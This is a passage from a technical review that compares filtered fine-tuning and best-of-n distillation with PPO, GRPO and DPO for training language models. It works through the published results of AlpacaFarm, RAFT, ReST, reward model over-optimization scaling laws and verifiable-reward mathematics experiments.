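| J-BOND variant | 76.1 | 77.4 | 65.8 | 7.86 → 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.2 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 7.99 → 8.20 |

WIND was the only method whose MT-Bench score rose over the rounds, and it spent less time generating data. But the differences are small, and the table doesn't include variation between runs or scores for the model before training. The three multiple-choice and mathematics scores also measure abilities that the preference model didn't directly reward. The experiment supports the claim that WIND is a more efficient way to run this kind of iteration, but gives only weak evidence that it produces a better model.

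### One target, different training methods

"Best-of-$n$ distillation" refers to the distribution that training targets, not to a particular training method. Most methods with this name lower the probability of bad responses.

| Method | Source of the training samples | Lowers bad responses directly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on winners | reference model, or the previous round's policy | no |
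| BoNBoN | reference model | yes |
| J-BOND | anchor and current policy | yes |
| WIND | the policy at the start of each round | yes |

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which trains a model for live voice conversations, describes its method as best-of-N distillation. The method resamples the model's lowest-scoring turns, pairs the best and worst alternatives, and trains on the pairs with DPO. The paper also compares DPO with several other objectives. Of the objectives compared, only supervised fine-tuning on the best alternative lacks a term that makes worse responses less likely.

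Only the version of best-of-n distillation that trains on winners alone removes RLHF's negative gradient. BoNBoN removes fresh samples but keeps the contrast between good and bad responses. J-BOND keeps both, and mainly changes the reward and the reference point for measuring the policy's drift.

Winners alone are enough to define the best-of-$n$ distribution, and exact training on them would reach it. So when BoNBoN beats winners-only training on the same samples, the negative gradient from the losers has made roughly the same target easier to reach with the available data and training steps. More winners or longer training might close some of that gap, but a comparison at only one amount of data and training can't show whether they would.

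## How close it comes with learned reward models

A model that perfectly distilled best-of-16 sampling would beat its starting point 94% of the time, as scored by the reward model. Only an experiment can show whether people would also prefer the distilled model and how much of the improvement survives training. The most direct experiment is AlpacaFarm, in which Dubois and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning, expert iteration, best-of-n sampling and PPO from the same starting model and had people judge the results.

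### Win rates in AlpacaFarm

The starting model was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. It wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, annotators chose the better one, and their choices were used to train a reward model. Expert iteration and PPO then used that reward model on 20,000 further instructions.

Dubois and colleagues ran this procedure twice. In one version, crowdworkers compared the training responses and judged the final models. In the other, 13 simulated annotators did both jobs. Each was GPT-4, ChatGPT or text-davinci-003 (an OpenAI model from 2022) with a different prompt. To imitate the inconsistency of human annotators, the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels. Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

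The win rate in this experiment is the share of 805 test instructions on which the judges preferred a model's response to one from text-davinci-003. The starting model's win rate is the baseline, because this measure, unlike the win rates in the previous section, does not directly measure improvement over the starting model.

| Method | Human feedback (%) | Simulated feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 44.3 ± 1.7 | 36.7 ± 1.7 |
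| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 37.9 ± 1.7 | 36.6 ± 1.7 |
| Expert iteration, one round | 45.7 ± 1.7 | 41.9 ± 1.7 |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 50.7 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 1.7 |
| PPO | 55.1 ± 1.7 | 46.8 ± 1.8 |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8 ± 1.7 |

With human feedback, PPO raised the win rate by 10.8 points and expert iteration raised it by 1.4, about 13% of PPO's gain. In simulation, PPO raised it by 10.1 points and expert iteration raised it by 5.2, about 51% of PPO's gain.

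The data are too noisy to show that the two shares differ, despite the large gap between them. The error bars are about the size of one standard error for 805 judgements. If the errors for different models are independent, each share has a standard error of roughly 21 percentage points. Two standard errors either side gives a range from below zero to about 55% for the human experiment and from about 10% to over 90% for the simulated one, so a true share of a third would fit both.

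The ranking of PPO above expert iteration is on firmer ground. With human feedback the gap is 9.4 points, about four standard errors, and in simulation it is 4.9 points, about two. Expert iteration's own gain with human feedback is smaller than the noise. (These error bars cover only the choice of test instructions and the judges' verdicts. Another training run with a different random seed could also give a different result.)

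Fine-tuning on the preferred responses uses the same human choices as the reward model, but it lowered the human win rate by 6.4 points. So extra supervised training on text people preferred does not explain PPO's gain. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the reward model may be an important ingredient. But DPO tied with PPO in simulation without a separate reward model. Unlike this fine-tuning, DPO also used the rejected responses.

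The simulated column is useful for ranking methods but not for predicting how much people will like a particular model. All the systems tested ranked almost identically in the two columns, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But when people judged the PPO model trained on simulated feedback, its win rate was 43%, no better than the supervised model's 44%.

### Where expert iteration loses ground

Expert iteration imitated the winners of best-of-16 sampling, so best-of-1024 is not quite the right target to hold it to. Fortunately, Dubois and colleagues also report a human win rate for best-of-16, which was about 51%. This makes it possible to divide PPO's 10.8-point gain into three parts:

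- Expert iteration beat the supervised model by 1.4 points.
- Best-of-16 sampling beat expert iteration by about 5.3 points.
- PPO beat best-of-16 sampling by about 4.1 points.

The second part is the loss from imperfect imitation. One round of training recovered about 13% of PPO's gain, but it would have recovered about 62% if it had reproduced best-of-16 exactly. The third part is PPO's advantage over best-of-16, which would remain even with perfect imitation. Each part has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the division is rough, but imperfect imitation seems to account for at least as much of the shortfall as the choice of best-of-16 as the target.

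Plain best-of-$n$ selection did much better than expert iteration with the same reward model, so the reward model was useful even without a policy gradient. Expert iteration scored low because one round of supervised learning mostly failed to transfer the improvement from selection to the model. Dubois and colleagues similarly conclude that acquiring the improvement from best-of-$n$ is not straightforward, and that this may be a reason to use a more complex algorithm such as PPO.

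A shortage of samples is unlikely to explain why expert iteration did worse than PPO. Expert iteration generated 16 responses to each of 20,000 instructions, or 320,000 in all, and trained on the 20,000 winners. PPO generated 512 responses per step and performed best after 40 to 80 steps, when it had trained on 20,000 to 41,000 responses. PPO therefore did better with roughly as much training text and far fewer generated responses. It was also faster, taking under two hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, while expert iteration took about four hours to sample and up to another hour to train.

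Expert iteration's samples all came from the starting model, so more rounds might have closed some of the gap. Another AlpacaFarm result is weak evidence that refreshing the samples isn't enough by itself. Quark samples from the current policy, sorts the responses by reward, trains on the top group with a KL penalty, and repeats. Rewards rose during training, but the simulated win rate was 35.6%, slightly below the supervised model's. The evidence is weak because Quark sorts all responses together, which favours prompts on which high scores come easily, and because it labels its training examples with a control token that plain expert iteration does not use.

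Some of the gains may be due to longer responses. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and the methods with higher win rates also produced longer responses.

| Model trained on human feedback | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 278 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 371 |
| Expert iteration on best-of-16 | 458 |
| Best-of-16 sampling | 565 |
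| PPO, 80 steps | 624 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 |

Length can't be the only explanation, because fine-tuning on preferred responses made the model's output a third longer and people liked it less. In the table, expert iteration acquired 63% of the extra length of best-of-16 but only about a fifth of its extra win rate, which suggests that some properties of the winners are easier to imitate than others. The win rates are too noisy for the second figure to be very reliable, but a model that learned to write longer answers but not much better ones would produce this pattern.

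### RAFT against PPO

The original tests of RAFT give the opposite result. Dong and colleagues also used LLaMA 7B, with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model that picked the preferred reply in 75% of held-out comparisons. They then used RAFT and PPO to train the fine-tuned model to score higher on this reward model.

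The table gives average reward on held-out prompts and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts people's preferred replies (lower is better). The last column gives the results of a human comparison, on 100 prompts, between each model's output and that of RAFT using 32 samples per prompt.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Human verdict on RAFT with 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 | not tested |
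| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 66 wins, 14 losses, 20 ties |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 44 wins, 32 losses, 24 ties |
| RAFT, 8 samples | 2.14 | 3.92 | 40 wins, 24 losses, 36 ties |
| RAFT, 32 samples | 2.29 | 4.03 | (this model) |

RAFT with 32 samples raised reward about 1.1 times as much as the better PPO run did. People also preferred it to both PPO models. The preference was clear against the model with the stronger KL penalty, but the lead over the other model, 44 wins to 32, could easily be chance.

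RAFT may have done so much better here than expert iteration did in AlpacaFarm partly because it ran for many rounds, while AlpacaFarm used only one. With 32 samples per prompt, RAFT ran for 10 to 12 rounds, each on 2,048 prompts. In a run with eight samples per prompt, Dong and colleagues observed that the best-of-8 policy improved along with the model, so each round had a better target than the previous one.

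The PPO baseline is another likely reason. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train all of PPO's weights, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. RAFT updated the whole model. They tried three KL coefficients and two learning rates for PPO and left its sampling settings at the software package's defaults. A lab with the same eight GPUs would face the same limits, so the experiment is a fair test of which method to use on that hardware. As an ablation, though, it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the negative gradient, because RAFT could also change all the weights.

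RAFT's replies were also 22% longer than those of the PPO model with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Dong and colleagues present the extra length as more detail, but it would have helped RAFT win if their judges preferred longer replies, as the AlpacaFarm crowdworkers did.

PPO had the better balance of reward and perplexity when the model stayed close to its starting point. RAFT changed the model more at first, but it had the better balance above a reward of about 1.85, because PPO's perplexity worsened quickly while RAFT's stayed fairly steady.

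### ReST against online reinforcement learning

Gulcehre and colleagues also ran PPO on their German-to-English benchmark, with Metric X, which scores translations without a human reference, as the learned reward model. PPO raised the supervised model's average reward only from 70.9 to 71.6, while ReST reached 77.8 after four Improve steps. PPO did no better than training on the model's own unfiltered output.

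This appears to be a tenfold advantage for filtering over reinforcement learning, 6.9 points against 0.7, although PPO had more samples, 24 million against 16 million. PPO also lost nearly 8 points of BLEU, an older measure that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, while ReST's BLEU score did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues thought the drop might mean that PPO was exploiting flaws in the reward model.

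The reward scores count against that reading, because a policy that exploits the reward model should score highly on it, and this one gained less than a point. Almost no extra reward with much worse BLEU looks more like a PPO run that did not work well. Its settings came from earlier research on translation, and the main text gives little sign of how much the researchers tuned them. If the full method barely improves on the supervised model, the gain is too small for the experiment to show which parts of reinforcement learning produced it.

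The human evaluation doesn't show how ReST compares with PPO either, because raters compared the ReST variants only with the supervised model. They preferred all of the variants, which is good evidence that filtering improved the translations.

ReST gives useful evidence that distillation can replace most of the sampling otherwise needed at test time. With fewer than 10 samples per sentence at test time, the best ReST model matched the reward that the supervised model needed best-of-200 sampling to reach. Translation may suit distillation better than instruction following does, since the source sentence limits what a good response can be and the experiment had 100 samples for every sentence.

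### Rejection sampling followed by PPO

Meta applied PPO to a Llama 2 model that rejection sampling had already improved. The results can therefore show what PPO adds after rejection sampling, but not how the two methods compare from the same starting point.

Meta also kept collecting human comparisons and updating its reward models between versions, so the algorithm was not the only difference between them. To credit an improvement to PPO, one would need to compare against a model trained with the same data and reward models, but with the extra compute used for more rejection sampling. Meta's decision to add PPO is evidence that its researchers expected a benefit, but it doesn't show how large any benefit was or which part of PPO produced it.

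### Why a higher reward-model score is not a better model

Both RAFT and ReST beat PPO when scored by the reward model used in training, but PPO won in AlpacaFarm, where people judged the final models. Part of the conflict may come from how the models were evaluated, because selecting for a high score also selects for responses that the reward model mistakenly rates highly.

In the simplest case, the reward model's error is random, so the score equals a response's true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with the same spread, best-of-16 sampling raises the score by 2.5 standard deviations of quality on average, but raises true quality by only 1.25. Sampling more responses always improves true quality further, but by half as much as it raises the score.

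Actual reward models behave worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of a human, as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Because the gold model can easily score any response, they could track true quality, as the gold model defines it, throughout.

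As optimisation proceeded, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score went on rising. This is *over-optimization*. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and for PPO, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ how fast it wears off. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for PPO. The best-of-$n$ policy is back to its starting quality at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For PPO this takes $e$ times the distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

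Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$ and found that it still held. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

PPO reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The divergence of best-of-$n$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO step, however, starts from the previous step's policy, and some of the changes add to the divergence but are unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. The same caution applies to results such as J-BOND's lead over REINFORCE, which Sessa and colleagues measured as reward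 at a given KL divergence.

The methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. PPO's gold score was lower at first but peaked higher than that of best-of-$n$. This is consistent with PPO's lead over best-of-16 and best-of-1024 in AlpacaFarm, and suggests that part of PPO's advantage is a real difference in the gold score each method can reach.

In AlpacaFarm, human win rates showed the same rise and fall. Best-of-1024 did no better than best-of-16 (50.7% and about 51%), although its reward model scores were higher. PPO peaked within the first 80 of 390 planned steps. Its 55.1% win rate therefore depends on stopping training at the right time, which can't be determined from the reward model's score.

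This affects filtered fine-tuning too. Under the composition rule, two exact rounds of best-of-32 would be equivalent to best-of-1024, so a few exact rounds would reach the point where people saw no further improvement. Imperfect imitation slows this down. A filtered method may score lower than PPO because it is a weaker optimiser, yet produce a better model if PPO has run past its peak. A method such as RAFT may also score higher than PPO yet produce a worse model. A fair comparison would stop each method at its own best point and have people judge the results.

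The quality of the reward model can change which method performs better. When Dubois and colleagues trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which are much more consistent than labels from a group of people, over-optimization disappeared and best-of-1024 did much better than PPO. When they went back to flipping 25% of the labels at random, over-optimization returned. So PPO's lead over best-of-$n$ with human feedback may depend on using a reward model trained on 10,000 noisy comparisons, and might not hold with a better one.

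PPO's advantage seems less likely to come from its explicit KL penalty, which most filtered methods lack. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it acted much like early stopping. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. In RAFT, adding a penalty kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the reward from 2.14 to 2.03, with little effect on perplexity.

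Over-optimization is also a concern for methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended this research to DPO and similar methods.

### Generalisation and diversity

A win rate on familiar kinds of prompts doesn't measure how well a model handles unfamiliar prompts or how varied its responses are, and training can change both. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both for supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 sampling and PPO in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They included best-of-$n$ as a control because it uses the reward model without training against it, which helps separate the effect of having a reward model from the effect of the optimisation method.

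Kirk and colleagues used two tasks, both with LLaMA 7B and learned reward models. For summarisation, they trained the models on Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles. For instruction following, they used the models released with AlpacaFarm and tested them on new instructions similar to the training ones, on a mixed public set, and on instructions with several steps that build on one another. GPT-4 judged the quality of the responses. Because the instruction-following models came from AlpacaFarm, the results on that task extend AlpacaFarm's experiment but don't independently replicate it.

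PPO generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly when the test prompts differed more from the training prompts. Its gain in AlpacaFarm is therefore unlikely to come from fitting one set of instructions.

However, PPO's responses to the same prompt were substantially less diverse than the supervised model's. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared them by shared word sequences, similarity in meaning, and how often one contradicted or implied another. On some measures, PPO's responses to different prompts were also more alike.

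In theory, filtered fine-tuning should also reduce diversity somewhat, since the best-of-$n$ distribution concentrates on high-ranking responses. Dong and colleagues report that RAFT with a sampling temperature of 1 was more diverse than the supervised model and produced 21% more unique word pairs than PPO on the same test prompts. But its responses were 22% longer than PPO's, which alone could account for the difference. Unique pairs made up about the same share of all word pairs (25.8% for RAFT and 26.2% for PPO). The counts also pool responses to all test prompts, so they don't measure variety among responses to the same prompt, which is where PPO lost the most.

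### The age of the evidence

The AlpacaFarm, RAFT and ReST comparisons all date from 2023, and the first two used a 7-billion-parameter model, which was small even then. Reward models and PPO implementations have had years to improve since, so a figure such as 13% or 110% describes one experiment, not how the methods compare in general.

The more recent *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) covers supervised fine-tuning, PPO, best-of-$n$ sampling, DPO and two other preference-learning methods, ORPO and KTO, but no model trained on filtered samples. It shows how much the ranking can depend on the quality being measured. On one set of prompts unlike the training data, PPO scored higher than DPO for conciseness (0.58 against 0.32) but lower for factuality (0.59 against 0.63) and safety (0.86 against 0.91). An overall preference score merges such differences, and one from crowdworkers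 who favour long answers would probably have penalised PPO for its conciseness.

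## How close it comes when answers can be checked

When a program checks the answers, a policy can't score well by exploiting a reward model's mistakes, however far it moves from its starting point. Researchers can train each method until it stops improving, then test it on the same kind of score it optimised. If filtered fine-tuning does worse than a policy gradient, the cause is the update or the samples.

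This also makes the experiments less informative about human feedback. A filter that works well with a nearly perfect scorer could do badly with a learned reward model, because training would give full weight to every bad response that got through.

(Checkers do make some mistakes. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found that a checker which required an exact answer line had marked 3,326 correct answers wrong in a run of 49,600 responses, and replaced it with a more lenient one.)

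### Expert iteration and PPO on word problems

An early comparison favoured expert iteration over PPO. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Havrilla, Du and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 models on GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of simple word problems. In each round of expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions to every training problem, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the rest. They repeated this until accuracy on held-out problems stopped rising. For PPO, they sampled four solutions per problem and gave a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt.

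| Starting model and test | Size | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human solutions, GSM8K | 7B | 41 | 48 | 44 |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions, GSM8K | 13B | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Pretrained only, GSM8K | 7B | 5 | 31 | 32 |
| Pretrained only, GSM8K | 13B | 3 | 40 | 41 |
| Pretrained only, SVAMP | 7B | 6 | 58 | 44 |
| Pretrained only, SVAMP | 13B | 5 | 69 | 51 |

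Expert iteration was ahead in four of the six comparisons and one point behind in the other two. PPO was restricted to LoRA, which gave expert iteration an advantage. Expert iteration also used more samples: starting from the fine-tuned models, it generated roughly ten times the 60,000 or so solutions PPO needed to reach its best accuracy. Both took about a day, because PPO's memory needs slowed its sampling. When Havrilla and colleagues cut expert iteration to four solutions per problem, starting from the pretrained model, it needed no more samples than PPO on GSM8K but finished a few points lower than it had with 96 per problem.

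They also tried adding a filter to PPO, training only on the best few solutions to each problem. Most settings of the filter did worse than training on all the solutions. So discarding samples doesn't seem to help in itself, even though a method that discards them did well.

Havrilla and colleagues think the two methods performed so similarly because neither explored much. Given 96 attempts per problem, most models of the same size could solve a similar range of problems, however they were trained. Training mainly made the first attempt more reliable. If the starting model can already find the solutions, filtering its samples leaves plenty of correct ones to train on, and a more sophisticated update adds less.

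They also suggest that PPO looks better with learned reward models because its clipping and KL penalty protect it from over-optimization, while expert iteration has no such protection. The results in the previous section give some reason to doubt this. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score, and in AlpacaFarm expert iteration fell short largely because it imitated best-of-16 poorly, which is the opposite of over-optimization. ReST, which Havrilla and colleagues cite among the cases where PPO did better, actually scored higher than PPO.

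### Rejection sampling against GRPO

Xiong and colleagues ran a closer comparison of methods that shared most of their settings. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller general model. The training data came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. At each iteration, the current policy generated four responses to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the final answers. RAFT then fine-tuned the current policy on the correct responses, while GRPO also used the incorrect ones.

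The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), with 16 sampled responses to each problem.

| Method | Trains on wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8 | not tested |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
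| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes, on some prompts | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 84% on Llama. RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%.

RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. With $\rho_t$ as the ratio for one token of a correct response, it maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\big) = \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\varepsilon)$$

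Only the upper limit matters, because every response in the objective is a correct one.

RAFT did worse during training with the importance-sampling ratio alone than with neither the ratio nor clipping. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping matters even if it rarely happens, because a few tokens with very large ratios can otherwise cause unbounded updates.

Together, the ratio and the clipping added 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. Moving from RAFT++ to GRPO, which also trains on wrong responses, added 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the gap between simple filtering and GRPO in this experiment therefore came from how the methods reused samples, not from the negative gradient. Prompt weighting probably doesn't mask a larger effect of the negative gradient, since GRPO with groups of four weights prompts almost evenly, as does a filter that keeps every success.

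GRPO and RAFT++ finished close together, and both more than doubled the starting model's accuracy. The results have no error bars or repeated runs, so the order of the two methods could easily be due to chance.

### The early lead and the loss of variety

RAFT++ and GRPO reached similar scores. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but its progress slowed sharply after about 100 iterations, and GRPO later overtook it.

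Xiong and colleagues connect the slowdown to *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A policy with low entropy writes nearly the same response each time. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO on both models, and RAFT++ improved more slowly once its entropy was low. This slowdown would be expected if the filter runs out of useful variety, because four nearly identical responses are usually all right or all wrong, and the policy learns no new way to solve the problem from either.

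To test the explanation, they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, a technique known as "clip higher". The change mostly affects unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 before clipping stops the increase, instead of 0.012. The change makes no difference to tokens with a probability above 0.83, which could never reach the old limit because a 20% increase would take them above 1.

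With this change, RAFT++ kept more of its entropy and did better later in training. So the loss of variety probably caused some of the slowdown, and it can be reduced without training on any wrong responses. But Xiong and colleagues tested this only on Llama and report the results as training reward curves, so it is unclear whether the change would remove GRPO's lead on new problems.

### Prompts on which every response is wrong

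Training on wrong responses did not always help. On Llama, plain REINFORCE, which learns from all of them using rewards of +1 and −1, did worse than the two methods that ignore them, scoring 1.7 points below RAFT and 3.4 below RAFT++.

To find out why GRPO does better than REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues trained Llama with several versions of REINFORCE. Dropping the prompts on which all four responses were wrong raised the training reward most, while dropping those on which all four were correct helped little by itself. Dropping both kinds gives the method they call Reinforce-Rej, which matched GRPO on both models. They conclude that GRPO does better mainly because it ignores all-wrong prompts.

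One variant that Xiong and colleagues tested doesn't fit this explanation well. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, which has the same effect as dropping the prompt when all four responses are wrong. It should therefore have improved on REINFORCE too, but it did not raise the reward, and it moved the policy further from its starting point. It differs from GRPO only in not dividing by the standard deviation, and they found that this division made little difference elsewhere. Either the runs are noisier than they look or the versions differed in some other way, such as the effective size of their steps.

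The experiment shows that classifying these methods only by whether they use negative examples is too coarse. REINFORCE and Reinforce-Rej both lower the probability of wrong responses, but on Llama, REINFORCE finished below RAFT++ and Reinforce-Rej finished slightly above it.

### A study in which filtering recovered little

Chaudhry got a very different result. The task was to start with a range of integers, apply a series of filters and transformations, and report a single number, such as the median of what is left. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on at most 100 problems, and committed to the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before any training run, which is unusual in this literature.

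The main comparison used 73 problems that the starting model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. The filtered method sampled 192 solutions to each problem from the starting model, then trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO trained for 300 steps, sampling eight new solutions to each of eight problems before each step. A third method filtered in three rounds, each with 64 solutions per problem sampled from the latest model. Chaudhry added this method after seeing the test results.

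The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems. Greedy accuracy, the main measure, uses one response per problem, with the model always picking its most probable token. Sampled accuracy averages eight responses per problem at a temperature of 1.

| Method | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| Filtering, one round | 66.9 ± 1.1 | 51.2 |
| Filtering, three rounds | 70.1 ± 0.5 | 58.5 |
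| GRPO | 77.8 ± 1.7 | 76.3 |
| GRPO with a reward for format only | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| GRPO with a random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 |

One round of filtering did not improve greedy accuracy. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher, and its lead was at least 10 points in each of the three pairs of runs with different random seeds. Three rounds of filtering reduced that lead by 3.2 points, or about 30%.

Lack of tuning does not explain why the filtered method did worse than GRPO. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length on each of three problem sets and picked the best by accuracy on separate validation problems. None of the 27 runs scored above 67% on those problems. GRPO used a single recipe, slightly modified from an earlier study of the same task.

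GRPO generated more solutions in the main comparison, 19,200 against 14,016. But when both methods generated 19,200, GRPO still led by 8.4 points on 100 easy problems and by 9.2 points on 100 problems of mixed difficulty. Chaudhry made these two comparisons, too, after seeing the test results, so they support the registered finding but don't independently confirm it.

The limit of 4,352 tokens per response may also have distorted the results. Any response that reached the limit scored zero, which worked against GRPO because its models wrote longer responses. GRPO's lead in the main comparison would still be 7.8 points even if every filtered response that hit the limit were counted as correct and every such GRPO response as wrong. When Chaudhry doubled the limit at test time, the lead grew to 15 points.

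The last two rows of the table are controls on the mixed set, with one run each. A random reward made the model much worse, so GRPO's gain depended on the checker. The format reward went to any finished response that clearly stated an answer, right or wrong. It lowered greedy accuracy but raised sampled accuracy by almost 18 points, slightly more than three rounds of filtering did. The gains from filtering in the second column may therefore come largely from learning to finish responses and state an answer.

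Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the hardest third of the test, the starting model solved 29% and the model trained with GRPO on the 73 problems solved 53%. The one-round filtered models solved between 23% and 30% across the three training sets. On the easiest third, where the starting model already solved 92%, the methods scored similarly.

A benchmark with few hard problems could hide this difference. On 500 problems from GSM8K, the starting model scored 88.0%, the one-round filtered models 90.9% to 91.9%, and the GRPO models 92.7% to 93.3%. The model rewarded only for format scored 93.2%. If Chaudhry had tested on GSM8K alone, filtering would have seemed to capture more than half of GRPO's gain, and the checker would have seemed unnecessary.

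### Whether GRPO's advantage is a choice of prompts

GRPO skips groups in which every response earns the same reward, so it filters prompts as well as weighting responses. If this *implicit filtering* explains why GRPO performs better, supervised learning on the prompts that remain should do about as well.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue for this explanation. They trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to classify pictures and locate objects. A model first answered each training example eight times. They called an example easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. Then they fine-tuned models on the correct labels for different subsets and compared them with models trained with GRPO on all the examples. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets unlike the training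 data.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| Supervised, medium only | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Supervised, easy and medium | 59.4 | 61.1 |

(For the last figure, Lu and colleagues print 62.1, but the four scores behind it average 61.1.)

Dropping the hard examples was enough for supervised learning to outperform GRPO. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the training data but produced much larger gradients than the others. In a separate test on equal-sized subsets, training the 7B model only on hard examples raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7 points and lowered it on artistic renditions by 14.

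This is good evidence that hard examples damage ordinary supervised learning, but it doesn't apply directly to filtered fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues trained on labels from the dataset, so the model had to imitate correct answers it never produced itself. Filtered fine-tuning trains only on the model's own correct answers, so it already leaves out the examples that did the damage.

Chaudhry tested the idea on filtered fine-tuning by training only on the 73 problems in the mixed set of 100 that would give GRPO something to learn from at the start. The registered prediction was that this would recover most of GRPO's advantage over filtering on the full mixed set, which turned out to be 8.2 points. Instead, accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Moving the same model to another machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so Chaudhry concludes only that selecting prompts did not help.

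The failure makes sense given which problems the selection removed. The starting model had failed 20 of the 27 in all eight attempts, and these contributed few correct solutions to the filtered training set anyway. It had always solved the other seven. Removing those should have helped the balance a little, but most of the remaining solutions were still to easy problems.

Selecting prompts in advance made no clear difference to GRPO either. On the mixed set, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from under 30% at the start of training to between 61% and 70% at the end. A fixed list of prompts can match GRPO's filter only at the start, because the filter drops problems once they become easy for the policy and adds others once the policy first solves them.

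Lu and colleagues also report one test of training a model on only its own correct responses, using school and multimodal mathematics problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, this filtering method scored 47.6% and GRPO 48.1% with the smaller model, and 53.2% and 53.1% with the larger one. This agrees with Xiong and colleagues that the two methods can perform about equally well. But supervised training on a stronger model's solutions did slightly better than both at each size, so the result could also mean that neither method taught the models much from these 6,400 problems.

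### Why the two studies can both be right

Xiong and colleagues found that filtering and GRPO performed almost the same, while Chaudhry found that filtering achieved little or nothing. The filtering methods in the two studies use broadly the same loss but different data.

| | Xiong and colleagues | Chaudhry, one round | Chaudhry, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems available | about 860,000 | 73 | 73 |
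| Solutions sampled per problem | 4 at a time | 192 | 64 per round |
| Source of samples | current policy, every iteration | starting model | latest model, three times |
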